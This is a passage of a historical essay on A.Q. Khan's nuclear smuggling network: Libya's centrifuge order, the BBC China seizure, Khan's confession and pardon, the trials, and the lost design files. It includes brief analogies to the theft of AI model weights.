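Khan's other sales were small enough to hide. Tahir recalled sending Iran two containers of used machines, and North Korea's centrifuges probably travelled on military transport planes. Libya's order was so large that it had to be shipped by sea over years. In October 2003, the Italian authorities seized five containers of SCOPE goods, which included 2,208 casings, enough for about a fifth of the machines on order. At that rate, SCOPE's parts for the full order would have filled more than twenty containers, in addition to Tradefin's eleven and everything from Turkey and Europe.

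The order also forced the organisers to use people who had no loyalty to Khan. SCOPE's staff kept delivery notes and had no reason to destroy them. Meyer kept everything, even after Wisser told him to melt down the steelwork and burn the drawings, because the system belonged to a client and, his lawyer said, he regarded it as "a work of art". Tahir did not tell the Malaysian police about South Africa, but the lathe in Libya and shipping records led investigators there. On 30 August 2004 the IAEA reported that it was still looking for process equipment that never reached Libya. Police found Tradefin's eleven containers two days later.

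Intelligence work and the size of Libya's order together exposed the network. American intelligence had at least partly penetrated it by 2000, before the L-2 parts went into production, and Urs Tinner later proved to have been working with the CIA. Even so, small deliveries might have continued for years, because the parts had innocent uses and Pakistan denied everything. Thousands of matching centrifuge parts on their way to Libya were much harder to explain. A seller of stolen AI weights would leave far less of a trail because he would not need factories or freight, although a buyer without specialised chips might still have to import them.

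SCOPE sent its last shipment to Dubai in August 2003. Tahir put five containers on the BBC China, a German-owned freighter, and American intelligence learned that the ship was carrying sensitive cargo to Libya.

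## 2000 to 2004: how the network was uncovered

Dutch intelligence began to monitor Khan in the early 1970s, about thirty years before the BBC China left Dubai, and from 1978 newspapers named him in reports on Pakistan's secret purchases, as Breivik and Toft note. But Western agencies mostly regarded him as a buyer until about 2000.

### What the agencies missed before 2000

James Lawler, who later led the CIA team that worked against the network, admits that the agency was "very slow". In an interview summarised in The Statesman's *How the CIA dismantled AQ Khan’s nuclear network*, he said his colleagues took Khan's work for Pakistan seriously but did not imagine that he would sell to other countries. He blamed limited resources and other Cold War crises, such as the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The invasion also gave Washington a reason not to press Pakistan. From 1985 the president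 had to certify that Pakistan had no nuclear weapon for American aid to continue, and presidents did so until 1990. Gordon Corera, in the Carnegie Council talk *Shopping for Bombs* (2006), said it was already fairly obvious that Pakistan had the bomb.

European agencies watched the middlemen more closely, monitoring their telephones and order books, according to Corera. One of the men told Corera he knew the authorities watched every deal he made with Khan. European businessmen also took part in the 1987 sale to Iran, and Khan received less than a quarter of the money. Some of the sellers were therefore probably under surveillance when they found their first foreign customer. But the authorities were looking for goods bound for Pakistan, and drawings handed over in Dubai did not pass through European customs. Corera thinks that if governments had broken up the buying network in the 1980s,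 the export business might not have grown out of it, which is plausible because many of the same people ran both.

By the early 1990s Western agencies suspected that Pakistan was helping Iran with centrifuges, according to Albright and Hinderstein, but little came of it. British intelligence also picked up occasional signs in the 1990s that Khan was discussing sales with other countries. It became clear only in early 2000 that these were not isolated incidents. UN inspectors had held the Project A.B. papers since 1995, but Khan and Pakistan denied making the offer, and Iraq had bought nothing.

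American analysts also underestimated Libya and then overestimated it. *Case Study*, the Libya chapter of a 2005 report by the US commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction, says that before 1999 they saw the country as "an inept bungler" without the industry or scientists for a weapons programme. In 2001, after learning how much Libya was buying, they officially estimated that it could have a nuclear weapon as early as 2007, eight years sooner than they had estimated in 1999. Inspections later showed that the 2007 date was unrealistic. The commission blamed a habit of treating purchases as proof of ability. Intelligence collectors had gathered far more information about what Libya bought than about whether its engineers could make any of it work.

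### How the CIA and MI6 got inside

By April 2000 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses secret intelligence for ministers, had evidence linking Khan to the supply of enrichment equipment to a customer in the Middle East, probably Libya. In September, when Libya received its two sample L-2s, the committee noted that the network was expanding to mass-produce parts. By March 2002 it knew that Khan was running the business through associates in Dubai and had set up production in Malaysia. In July it concluded that the network was central to every aspect of Libya's weapons programme. The British and American agencies followed a single plan, and the British agencies had decided early on to share everything at working level, however sensitive.

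Lawler gives the most detailed account of the methods, although he gave it about twenty years later. He served in the CIA from 1980 to 2005, and the Intelligence Studies Project at the University of Texas lists him as chief of the CIA's "A.Q. Khan Nuclear Takedown Team". When he returned to headquarters in 1994, he decided that he had to become a proliferator to defeat proliferators. He modeled his approach on the Trust, a fake resistance movement that the Soviet secret police used in the 1920s to trap their opponents. The CIA set up companies abroad that posed as ordinary sellers of nuclear-related equipment and supplied goods with hidden faults. He said that no more than ten people at headquarters worked on this full time.

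The CIA has released few records against which to check Lawler's memories. He recalled that the BBC China carried "hundreds of thousands" of nuclear components, while other accounts put the number in the thousands. His general description is more credible than his figures, because a separate account of the Tinner family also describes the CIA feeding faulty parts to the network.

*The Conning Khan Caper Revealed* (2008), published by the military news site StrategyPage, states that the CIA hired Friedrich Tinner and his two sons and directed them from 2001 to 2004, but it cites no documents. The 2001 start date may be too late, because American intelligence knew by 2000 that the network was sending centrifuge technology to Libya. Either the Tinners had started earlier or the agency had another source. Switzerland later destroyed many of the family's files, which makes the question harder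 to settle.

Urs Tinner was well placed to help because he oversaw production at SCOPE, the Malaysian workshop. According to a press account reposted by OODA Loop, the CIA had penetrated the factory, and spy satellites tracked the finished parts to Dubai, where somebody relabelled them as used machinery. Tinner took the factory computer's hard disk away with him, which kept his employers from learning what they had made, but he may also have been collecting evidence for the CIA.

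The effect of the sabotage is harder to establish. StrategyPage claims that it caused Libya to drop its programme and delayed Iran's. The claim about Libya is weak, because inspectors found the L-2 parts still in their boxes, and Libya could hardly have given up because of faults in machines it had never assembled.

British and American intelligence also failed to detect a further shipment that reached Libya in March 2004, according to Business Recorder. American officials told the Los Angeles Times that they were surprised by the quantity and sophistication of the equipment Libya surrendered.

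### Acting early or watching longer

The CIA had enough information by 2000 to know that Khan was selling to Libya, but the network kept operating for more than three years. *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (Tobey, 2017), an article in a CIA journal, quotes the reasoning of George Tenet, the agency's director at the time. Tenet wrote that the natural instinct is to act on the first scrap of intelligence about nuclear smuggling. But an agency that does so may remove only the visible part of a network, which then grows back, and it loses track of what the customers are doing. The British government delayed for the same reasons.

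The agencies also lacked a good way to stop Khan. He was a national hero in Pakistan, and after September 2001 Washington needed Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda. Corera told the Carnegie Council that British and American officials debated vigorously what to do, and that they considered blowing up the Malaysian workshops but rejected the idea. To end the network, they would have had to stop businessmen in several countries at once and convince each government that the intelligence was right, even though much of it came from agents they could not expose.

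The argument for acting earlier is that the network kept delivering. After early 2000, Libya received the uranium hexafluoride, the bomb drawings and all its L-2 parts. Corera writes that from 2002, members of the network in Dubai were copying the centrifuge designs onto CDs. By January 2003, the Joint Intelligence Committee was particularly worried about the progress Libya might make.

*Fallout*, by Catherine Collins and Douglas Frantz, calls the operation "too little, too late", according to a summary by its publisher, Simon & Schuster, because the ring had already sold Iran the technology that brought it to the brink of a weapon. This criticism applies better to the 1990s than to the years when the agencies were watching the ring. Iran's last known contact with the network was in about 1999, before the agencies understood the trade, so an arrest in 2000 would not have taken back what Iran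 already had.

The hardware delivered to Libya during the wait did little harm. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, judges that Khan's supplies did not bring the country appreciably closer to a weapon, because it had too little industrial and scientific capacity to use them. The files remained a risk, since anyone with a copy could pass it on after the network was gone. If the agencies had closed the network in 2000, they might have prevented the sale of the bomb drawings and the copying in Dubai.

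They probably could not have closed the network in 2000. In September 2003 Tenet showed Musharraf blueprints that should never have left Pakistan, and Pakistan still took four months to detain Khan. With the weaker evidence available in 2000, Washington would probably have got a denial and alerted Khan that he was being watched. There is a stronger case for acting in mid-2002, when British analysts already understood Libya's programme and Malaysian production was only starting, although the bomb drawings had reached Libya by then.

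### Natanz

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group disclosed a secret nuclear site at Natanz during a press conference in Washington. IAEA inspectors first entered the site in February 2003. According to Corera, they walked past a single centrifuge in a glass case into a hall with a working group of machines, then saw a much larger hall with room for about 50,000 centrifuges. When Olli Heinonen, one of the inspectors, asked his escort how Iran had done it, the escort said the information came from the internet.

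Trevor Edwards, a British inspector, had worked at Urenco in the 1970s and recognised the machines. Inspectors also noticed distinctive changes to the Dutch design, so Corera's claim that every detail matched the models Edwards remembered is probably too strong. The changes suggested that the design had reached Iran through another country's programme. In September 2003 the IAEA's board asked all countries to help explain Iran's purchases, and Albright and Hinderstein read "all countries" as diplomatic code for Pakistan. The inspectors had traced Khan through his customer, Iran, without the CIA's agents.

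### Libya's approach and the evidence for Musharraf

Libya approached Britain as the Iraq War began, on 20 March 2003. Muammar Qadhafi's son Saif al-Islam and his intelligence chief, Musa Kusa, told MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, that Libya wanted to "clear the air" about its weapons programmes, and asked it to involve the Americans. They used a channel that the agencies had set up to deal with the Lockerbie bombing. Tobey, who interviewed nine former senior officials, gives the fullest account of what followed. George W. Bush and Tony Blair agreed to test the offer through their intelligence services, and Stephen Kappes of the CIA led the American side.

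The talks went slowly. In April Kusa conceded that Libya had broken almost every arms control treaty it had signed, but he wanted the other side to make a gesture first. Kappes refused to offer anything until the CIA could check. Meetings in May and August did not resolve the disagreement. In September Qadhafi received the two intelligence officers, shouted about American and British crimes for almost fifteen minutes, and then said that he wanted to "clean the file". He rejected inspections but agreed that technical experts might "visit". Libya kept accepting centrifuge parts throughout these months.

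The Americans meanwhile prepared to move against Khan. Stopping a shipment would alert him that they had found him out, so they went to Musharraf first. On 24 September 2003 Bush met Musharraf at a New York hotel and asked him to see Tenet the next morning. Tenet told Musharraf that Khan had stolen Pakistan's secrets and sold them to the highest bidders, and showed him drawings, diagrams and the names of the buyers. Tenet presented Khan as a traitor to Pakistan because accusing him of spreading nuclear weapons would have carried less weight in a country that revered him.

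Tobey, following Tenet's and Musharraf's memoirs, reports that Musharraf briefly thanked Tenet and said he would take care of it. In Lawler's version, which also appears in Rediff's *I'm going to kill that son of a* (2025), Musharraf threatened to kill Khan. Lawler was recalling a briefing that Tenet gave. Musharraf called the briefing one of the most embarrassing moments of his presidency. He could have given either reply whether he had not known about the sales or had known and needed to look shocked.

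### The seizure of the BBC China

American and British agencies discovered the centrifuge cargo in late September, according to officials cited three months later in HeraldNet's *Parts interception may have forced Libya’s hand* (2003). The officials valued it at tens of millions of dollars. SCOPE's entire order was worth about $3.4 million, so they were presumably counting what Libya paid for the parts, unless they exaggerated.

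Washington asked Germany for help because the ship's owners were German. The German authorities and the shipping company had the captain change course after he passed through the Suez Canal, and a US Navy ship escorted him to Taranto in southern Italy, according to DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya*. Tobey dates the arrival to 3 October, while RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* (2023) gives 4 October. Officials gave the captain the numbers of five containers, which American military trucks took to a guarded warehouse. The papers listed the contents as used machine parts.

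The two governments kept the seizure secret for almost three months. RUSI points out that the containers gave them evidence they could show other governments without revealing their agents. On 6 October Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, took more evidence to Musharraf in Islamabad. The next day a British officer told the Libyans that the ship had not reached them.

Bush administration officials credited the seizure to their Proliferation Security Initiative, a 2003 agreement among governments to stop suspect cargoes. Tenet wrote that the initiative had "almost nothing to do with" the seizure, while Kappes held that it was the reason the ship could be brought into harbour. Tobey thinks the agencies would have caught the ship anyway, but that Germany's and Italy's membership made it easier. His view fits the record best, because the governments needed agents and intercepts to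 identify the ship and the help of Germany and Italy to have legal power over it.

### Did the seizure cause Libya's decision?

Libya told the British officer that people who knew nothing of the talks had arranged the shipment before the talks began. The order did predate the talks, but the parts left Malaysia in August 2003, five months after Saif and Kusa made their approach, so somebody in Tripoli had either failed to cancel the order or chosen not to.

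Libya then let in a team of American and British experts from 19 to 29 October. The team found its hosts evasive and left convinced that they were hiding things, especially about the nuclear programme. In late November Kappes and his British colleague confronted the Libyans with more evidence. During a second visit, from 1 to 12 December, Libya admitted to a nuclear weapons programme and to having bomb designs from Khan. After six hours of negotiation in London on 16 December, a telephone call from Blair to Qadhafi and several rejected drafts, Libya announced on 19 December that it would give up its programmes.

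Officials and commentators have given different reasons for Libya's decision to open its programmes. The commission called the seizure "a critical factor". The White House said only that it may have been a factor, and Mail & Guardian's *Uranium kit seizure pushed Libya to come clean* (2004) noted that the talks had been going on for six months by then. Douglas Feith, a senior Pentagon official, credited Bush's threats, according to The Washington Times (2004). The date of the approach supports his view. Saddam Hussein's capture three days before the London meeting also supports it, and the chief American negotiator believed the capture weighed on the Libyans.

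But Qadhafi had been trying to improve relations with the West since the late 1990s, mostly for economic reasons. Before the agencies learned of the large centrifuge purchases, American political analysts had predicted that he might give up his weapons programmes as a natural next step. The commission thought his enrichment programme may also have influenced him, because it had produced nothing after years of work and a great deal of money.

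Libya's approach came more than six months before the seizure, so the seizure did not cause it. But until October the Libyans wanted better relations without a full declaration or inspections, and the seizure made that harder to get. Foreign experts were in the country twelve days after the British officer confronted the Libyans about the ship. Lawler remembers the Libyans admitting everything as soon as they saw the evidence, but the October visit shows that they held back for two more months. Tobey calls the decision "incremental", which is more accurate than attributing it to a single turning point. He also reports Saif's claim that the discreet handling of the seizure had persuaded his father that the Americans did not mean to humiliate him.

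A later discovery supports the idea that Libya disclosed mainly what it thought the agencies already knew. After Qadhafi fell in 2011, the new Libyan government announced that it had found several hundred undeclared munitions filled with mustard agent. The agencies had known about the centrifuges and the bomb design but not about these munitions. Without the seizure, Libya might well have declared its old chemical stocks and concealed some of the centrifuges. The witnesses are mostly American and British officials who had reason to stress the role of intelligence, but the dates do not depend on their opinions.

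### Pakistan's response

Pakistan still resisted arresting Khan after Tenet's and Armitage's visits. Early in 2004 Colin Powell told Musharraf by phone that Washington would make its information public within weeks, so he should deal with the matter first. "The next thing we knew," Powell said later, Khan was in custody. Fox News' *The A.Q. Khan report by Pakistan ISI* reproduces the Pakistani intelligence service's version, in which the government began a thorough inquiry after press reports and after Iran and Libya had agreed to give up their programmes. The service had an obvious reason not to mention that the CIA had shown Musharraf the drawings in September. Even so, the threat of publicity seems to have influenced Musharraf more than the secret evidence did.

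### What gave the network away

Investigators uncovered Khan's network through people, payments, a customer who talked, and centrifuge parts on a freighter. A sale of model weights would also involve people, payments and a customer who might talk, but there would be no parts or freighter to find.

- People inside the network worked for the CIA, and others bought from companies that the CIA secretly owned. The agencies also overheard the middlemen, who at one point were gossiping that Khan had found another customer. Nobody has established who that was.
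- The parts carried the history of their design. An inspector who had worked at Urenco could identify its machine in Iran, and thousands of identical casings were hard to pass off as oil equipment.
- The cargo needed a ship, which had an owner, a flag and a predictable route. Germany and Italy could therefore act even though Malaysia and Dubai had let the goods through.
- Payments passed through banks in several countries, and British intelligence learned which ones. The financial picture was incomplete. RUSI retells Tenet's story that when the CIA told the Libyans they had paid Khan $100 million, they answered that they thought the price was $200 million.
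- Libya gave up its equipment and documents and informed on its suppliers, while Iran's disclosures to inspectors supplied a second set of evidence. Alarm spread among the suppliers, and one in South Africa allegedly received a text message, quoted by the Mail & Guardian (2006): "They have fed us to the dogs."

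## 2004 to 2012: confession, pardon, trials and the dispute over who was responsible

Khan confessed in English on Pakistani television on 4 February 2004. He said that investigators had shown him evidence of sales over two decades and that much of it was accurate. He called the sales unauthorised and blamed them on errors of judgement made in good faith. He said that his subordinates had followed his instructions and that no government official had ever approved the trade. He named no customers. Breivik and Toft, who print the full text, add that he reportedly signed a twelve-page confession, which Pakistan did not publish.

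Musharraf's pardon the next day was conditional, but he did not mention taking back the millions Khan had earned. Asked about the pardon, a State Department spokesman said he did not think it was for the United States "to sit in judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *Closing Pandora's Box* (2004). Six weeks later Washington announced that it would designate Pakistan a major non-NATO ally, a status that makes military aid easier.

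Pakistan put Khan under house arrest and refused to let the IAEA or the United States interview him, saying he knew too much about its weapons. The IAEA could only send written questions through the government. Some reportedly went unanswered, and nobody abroad could check whether the replies were complete or even came from Khan. Pakistan also questioned between 11 and 25 KRL employees, held most of them for some weeks and prosecuted none. In May 2006 its foreign ministry said it had investigated thoroughly and shared its conclusions.

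### How Khan withdrew his confession

In a December 2003 letter to his wife, before he confessed, Khan wrote that he and his colleagues had sent centrifuge drawings and parts to Iran because a top general asked for them. He scribbled in the margin that the general "must have got money for it ($1 million)", though the note is ambiguous and may mean that Khan himself got the money. Pollack (2012), in *The Secret Treachery of A.Q. Khan*, reads it as Khan's admission that he took the money.

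Khan began to speak in public again as Musharraf's power weakened. He said the military agency in charge of nuclear security had drafted the televised statement, and he had refused to read it until the agency added the words about good faith. On 6 February 2009 the Islamabad High Court declared his questioning unconstitutional and freed him from house arrest. The Obama administration warned that he was still a "serious proliferation risk", and Pakistan kept restricting his travel.

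Pollack points out that by 2012 Khan had said at different times that he acted for the army, that he acted alone, that the army alone was responsible and that foreigners did it all. He needed a pardon in 2004, and after 2009 he had a reputation to repair and an interest in politics, so neither his confession nor his retraction is strong evidence on its own.

### The trials

By early 2007 prosecutors had charged about fifteen people in eight countries, by Breivik and Toft's count. Only three had been convicted and imprisoned: Slebos and two dealers based in Germany, Ernst Piffl and Rainer Vollmerich. All three had supplied Pakistan, and none was imprisoned for reselling centrifuge technology to another country. Vollmerich received the longest sentence, just over seven years, for falsifying papers on goods he sent to Pakistan through South Africa.

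The verdicts on the Libyan deal came later and were mostly lighter in practice.

| Associate | Accusation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| B.S.A. Tahir | Organising shipments and payments | Malaysia detained him without trial in 2004 and released him in 2008 |
| Urs, Marco and Friedrich Tinner | Helping Libya's weapons programme, in breach of Swiss law on war material | In 2012 a Swiss court gave Urs 50 months, Marco 41 months and Friedrich a suspended 24 months; the brothers had already served their time in custody |
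| Gotthard Lerch | Helping Libya obtain enrichment equipment, in breach of German arms and export law | His first trial collapsed over procedural mistakes; a second court gave him five and a half years in 2008 |
| Gerhard Wisser | Making and exporting enrichment equipment in South Africa without permits | He pleaded guilty in 2007 and received 18 years, suspended, with three years under supervision |
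| Daniel Geiges | The same | He pleaded guilty in 2008 and received 13 years, suspended |
| Henk Slebos | Exporting controlled goods from the Netherlands to Pakistan | In 2005 a Dutch court gave him a year in prison, eight months of it suspended, and a fine; he appealed |

Johan Meyer, whose firm built the pipe system for Libya, spent six days in custody. South African prosecutors then dropped charges that could have put him in prison for fifteen years, and his testimony led them to Wisser. British and Emirati investigators closed their inquiries into Peter Griffin without prosecuting him. He won damages from a London newspaper that had claimed Malaysia found him guilty. Twelve years after the confession, MacCalman (2016) judged that very few members of the network had been successfully prosecuted.

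### Why the penalties were light

Export law was part of the reason. Most of the components had ordinary industrial uses, and few were individually on a control list, so prosecutors had to show that a supplier had lied on a form or knew where the goods were going. Malaysian police said the authorities there had no duty to inquire even into exports of items with only nuclear uses. Breivik and Toft suspect that low maximum penalties also kept sentences down. That can't explain every case, since Marco Tinner faced up to 32 years under Turkish law and Wisser was sentenced to 18 in South Africa. Courts and prosecutors in several countries could have pursued long sentences but settled for less.

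Prosecutions often faltered because the best evidence belonged to intelligence agencies. German police arrested Urs Tinner in October 2004, and Switzerland then asked the United States for information about the family without success. In May 2008 the Swiss president announced that his government had destroyed the Tinner files, reportedly some 30,000 documents, to keep them from terrorists or other states. Dick Marty, a Swiss senator, asked why the government had not locked them away instead. The family had worked for the CIA, which gave both governments a reason to avoid a full trial. Piffl, whose firm supplied Khan, was also an informant. At the end of his trial in 1998 he let slip that he had begun helping German intelligence to follow Pakistan's purchases. German intelligence would have lost this access if Khan had followed the court reports, but he kept ordering from the firm until 2001.

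Witnesses and records were scattered across countries that did not help one another. German authorities asked Liechtenstein, Switzerland, Malaysia and South Africa for help with Lerch's case and had received no answer by early 2007. Albright and Hinderstein found prosecutors who did not know what investigators elsewhere had learned about their own citizens. The IAEA and the United States ran separate inquiries, partly because American officials feared that the agency would leak information. Khan, the most important witness, was in Islamabad, where only the military could question him, as the Independent Institute noted.

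Perkovich (2006), reviewing Gordon Corera's book *Shopping for Bombs*, warns against treating Khan as an evil individual whose deeds reveal no flaws in the international system. The trials support him, because several of Khan's suppliers had been under investigation since the 1980s and governments had let them carry on. Clary, as quoted by Dawn, called the Europeans' impunity "a costly embarrassment to Western governments".

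### A private business, a state policy or something in between

Musharraf's government maintained that Khan had acted for personal gain and had deceived his superiors. Clary largely agreed in his 2005 thesis. He found no proof that the state knew of the transfers, and he argued that it had too much to lose and too little to gain from them. Khan and his colleagues had visibly profited, and their money turned up in bank accounts in Pakistan, Dubai and Switzerland. Soon after Musharraf took power, Pakistan's anti-corruption bureau had compiled a dossier on Khan that listed several expensive houses and $8 million in accounts. The bureau suspected him of taking kickbacks and of ordering more than he needed to skim the payments.

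The dossier also weakens the official line. Musharraf knew that Khan was corrupt and later said he had forced Khan out of KRL in 2001 to stop him from passing on more secrets. Yet he gave Khan a new title as an adviser and did not arrest him until the Americans threatened to publish what they knew. Musharraf seems to have been reluctant to act against a national hero rather than unaware of what Khan was doing.

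Matthew Kroenig, an American political scientist, takes the opposite view in *Exporting the Bomb* (2010) and counts the transfers as state assistance. He argues that governments share nuclear technology for strategic reasons, mainly when the recipient will cause more trouble for a stronger rival than for them. Pakistani institutions gave customers the impression that the state approved the sales. The government published announcements that it could export nuclear equipment. At an arms fair in Karachi in November 2000, KRL's staff handed out brochures for nuclear products and told a visiting journalist that everything on offer had official clearance. Pakistani intelligence later denied that the brochures were genuine.

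A third group of writers thinks that responsibility differed from one customer to another. The most detailed account of this view is a chapter, reposted by the blogger Tahir, from a 2007 dossier by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London research institute. It places Khan's dealings on a range, with his purchases for Pakistan at the state end and his sales to Libya at the private end. Bruno Tertrais, a French strategic analyst, also doubts that one state strategy lay behind the exports. Hassan Abbas, who had worked inside Pakistan's security establishment, argues in a book reviewed in Open Magazine's *The Paradoxical State* that proliferation from Pakistan has no single explanation.

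General Zia, who ruled Pakistan until 1988, reportedly told his nuclear managers to "play around" with the Iranians and give them nothing of substance. General Beg, who succeeded him as army chief, openly favoured Iran. Henry Rowen, a Pentagon official, said Beg told him in 1990 that Pakistan would share nuclear technology with Iran if American support fell short. Robert Oakley, the US ambassador, said Beg told him in 1991 of an understanding with Iran to trade nuclear help for oil and conventional weapons. By Oakley's account, Pakistan's president and prime minister then told Iran they would not carry it out.

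Beg dismissed Rowen's story as a lie. He later admitted that Khan had told him about a transfer of used centrifuges, but said Khan had assured him that they were outdated and would be of little use to Iran in the short run. An army chief therefore knew about at least one sale and apparently did not stop it. Benazir Bhutto said that officers and scientists had approached her several times between 1988 and 1990 because they wanted to export nuclear technology, and that she had refused. She had her own reasons to blame the army, which had kept her out of KRL during her first term. But no order to Khan has come to light. A policy that depended on Beg and the president of his time should also have ended when they left office, yet the sales to Iran expanded in 1994, after both had gone.

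**North Korea.** Apart from the probable use of military planes, the main evidence against Pakistan's army is that it had supervised nuclear matters since 1977. According to the IISS dossier, the officers who negotiated for the missiles probably knew something about the centrifuges. The letter of July 1998 would also be evidence against the army if the generals it names received the money.

Pakistan had little reason to help Libya. Relations had soured after Zia hanged Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, Qadhafi's friend, in 1979, and they recovered only when Musharraf visited in 2000. Libya paid $100 million, a small sum for a government to risk its new alliance with Washington over. The network also included a bomb design as an extra, and a government would hardly have been so casual with one. David Albright told Pollack that Khan had to have the 10,000 centrifuges made abroad because somebody would have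 noticed if KRL's workshops had made them. If the state had approved the order, Khan would not have needed to hide it from the people around him. Even so, the first twenty machines came from a guarded Pakistani laboratory.

The mixed view fits this evidence best. Some senior officers probably knew of the Iranian and North Korean sales and let them pass, whereas the Libyan deal was mostly the network's own. This view also fits the doubts of Albright and Hinderstein, who report that many experts distrust Khan's claim to have acted alone. The IISS dossier cautions that an official who knew about a sale was complicit in it but did not necessarily authorise it. The pardon does not help decide the matter, because Musharraf would have wanted to avoid putting a national hero on trial even if he had no guilty officers to protect.

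### Why Khan sold

Money is the simplest explanation, and Khan received a great deal of it. He owned a hotel in Mali and a villa on Iran's Caspian coast as well as his estates in Pakistan. But according to the Pakistani intelligence summary, some of the proceeds from Iran and Libya went to schools and welfare projects. Pollack argues that Khan craved admiration and needed the cash to buy it. Khan's website listed 63 gold medals, he paid to restore the tomb of a Muslim conqueror, and institutions across Pakistan carried his name. His estranged former psychiatrist said this was not really generosity, because it let Khan drive past buildings that reminded him of his own greatness.

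Khan's resentment of the West was probably sincere. He felt that the Dutch court had insulted his abilities, and he had watched Western firms compete to sell him equipment while their governments condemned him. He told his interrogators that more nuclear states would draw some Western attention away from Pakistan. The Arms Control Association thinks this argument could have been plausible in the late 1980s, when American pressure was growing. It makes little sense for 2002, when discovery was bound to bring that attention back.

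Khan's claim that he was helping other Muslims is the least convincing. North Korea is not a Muslim country, and in 1990 his middleman offered a bomb to Iraq, which had just fought an eight-year war against his customer Iran. In early 2004 he told the Pakistani authorities that he had never seriously believed Iran and Libya could master the technology. If he meant it, he had taken money from fellow Muslims for something he expected to fail, but he may have been lying to make the sales look harmless, in which case the statement is weak evidence of his motives.

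His reasons probably changed with the customer. For North Korea, rivalry with the PAEC mattered, because the missiles kept his laboratory important. Libya had come to terms with him by 1997 and ordered its main plant before he lost KRL in 2001. The IISS dossier suggests that he pursued the Libyan deal partly to show what he could do after that loss. Hurt pride may explain why he carried on, but the dates don't support it as his reason for making the deal. His European partners did not share his grievances, and profit was enough of a motive for them.

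### What made the sales possible

Khan held the designs, knew the suppliers and had the authority to move goods, and nobody checked how he used them. A colleague with only the designs would have had to find manufacturers, and a middleman would have had little to sell without the designs.

The government had set up a small office to solve the laboratories' money and security problems, but the office had no power to regulate them. Zia then ordered more secrecy inside the programme because he feared American spies, so fewer people could see what Khan was doing. Only the president could question Khan's shipments. From 1976 nobody checked his foreign travel, and his itinerary was a state secret. KRL's security staff reported to Khan, and their job was to keep foreign agents out. He also employed at least twenty journalists to praise him and disparage his rivals, which made it harder for politicians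 to confront him.

After Zia's death, the president, the prime minister and the army chief competed for power until Musharraf's coup in 1999. Each could assume, or later claim, that one of the others was supervising Khan. Khan made most of his deals in these years. Washington's other priorities in Pakistan also helped him.

The PAEC offers a rough comparison. It worked on the same weapons programme but answered to the government, and no investigator has accused it of selling to Libya. This supports the idea that supervision mattered, though the PAEC also had neither Khan nor a comparable circle of foreign businessmen.

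Khan continued the trade after the government dismissed him from KRL in March 2001. He moved his operations to Dubai, where he still had access to the drawings, the suppliers and the customer. The government had not recovered what he had copied or stopped him from travelling. A government that dismissed an official who had already copied a model's weights would face the same problem.

### The fourth customer

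Members of the network sometimes spoke of a "fourth customer". Olli Heinonen told Pollack that the phrase was code and that the IAEA never learned whom they meant. The agency also found records of shipments that it could not match to anything it had recovered. Suspicion fell mainly on the Middle East. Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, said he had rejected a written offer from Khan in 2001. A large building in north-eastern Syria that resembled the plans for Libya's plant turned out to be a cotton-spinning factory.

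Pollack, writing in *Playboy*, suggests that Khan also sold centrifuge technology to India, Pakistan's enemy. He argues that besides Pakistan, only Iran, North Korea and India are known to run the kind of centrifuge Khan sold, and that the first two bought from him. Documents that India gave to potential suppliers describe a machine very close to the German G-2, which Khan had copied as the P-2. According to a South African court document, Wisser sold equipment to India's enrichment programme from the late 1980s, while also working for Khan's. Musharraf wrote in his memoir that Khan gave his interrogators two different explanations of how India might have got the design. Pollack takes the change in Khan's story as a sign of guilt. He thinks Khan could have justified such a sale to himself because India already had plutonium bombs and Khan considered its centrifuge engineers hapless.

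There is fairly good evidence that India's design came from somebody in or near the network, but only weak evidence that Khan sold it. Wisser and Lerch could have sold it without him. South African prosecutors alleged that Wisser and Geiges offered centrifuge technology to another client between 1988 and 1990, and that the client declined because the technology was stolen. Pakistan was also not the only possible source, since firms and individuals, mainly German, had helped Iraq build centrifuges adapted from Urenco's designs. Khan may have told conflicting stories only because he had no good answer when his interrogators raised the subject.

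The dates also weaken the case that India was the fourth customer. By Pollack's account, India was experimenting with such machines before 1992 and later advertised in newspapers for parts. The missing shipments came from production for Libya a decade later. Even if India got its design through Khan's associates, it may not have been the fourth customer, and there may have been no fourth delivery at all. Some of the missing goods could have been Libya's, hidden or destroyed when the network broke up. Heinonen still did not know whether somebody had dumped them or was keeping them.

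## 2004 to 2026: what the customers built, and the copies that could not be recalled

Investigators could look for the network's missing shipments because shipping papers showed they had been sent, but the design documents left no such trail. In September 2008 the IAEA warned that the network's electronic files were easy to pass on. These included centrifuge designs and information on the design of nuclear weapons, the latter of which the agency found "more disturbing".

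The warning was based on interviews with members of the network, files they held and information from governments. Several people in the network had access to a substantial amount of information on making a nuclear weapon. Some had instructions for making and testing weapon components that were more up to date than the uranium metal document found in Iran. A news agency story in Dawn went further, saying the electronic format had given access to a potentially unlimited number of clients, whether governments or individuals. That was a possibility, but the IAEA did not say that anyone beyond the known customers had received the files.

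### The files on the Tinners' computers

The best-documented copies belonged to the Tinners, a family of Swiss engineers who had worked for both Khan and the CIA. Swiss authorities collected their files as evidence in 2004. Crail's *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence* reports that the files included digital copies of an advanced nuclear weapon design, believed to be Pakistani, that may have been shared with Iran or North Korea.

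David Albright alleged that Khan had supplied the Tinners with plans for weapons that could be used on North Korean and Iranian long-range missiles. Khan replied that neither he nor Pakistan had "had anything to do with what Tinner or his sons had on their computers", according to Swissinfo's *Pakistani nuclear expert denies supplying plans*. If the plans were Pakistani, someone with access to Pakistan's weapons programme must have released them, but Khan was not the only person with that access.

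The Swiss cabinet secretly destroyed the most sensitive files in November 2007 and defended the decision after it became public. Pascal Couchepin, the Swiss president in 2008, said Switzerland was not allowed to keep such plans, according to Swissinfo's *Government confirms nuclear papers destroyed*. The government cited the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Swiss members of parliament answered that no treaty obliged the country to destroy anything. DW reported that the IAEA had apparently offered a choice between handing the files to one of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states and destroying them. The IAEA also said Switzerland could store the files safely, which weakens the government's case, since the agency was as worried about the designs as anyone.

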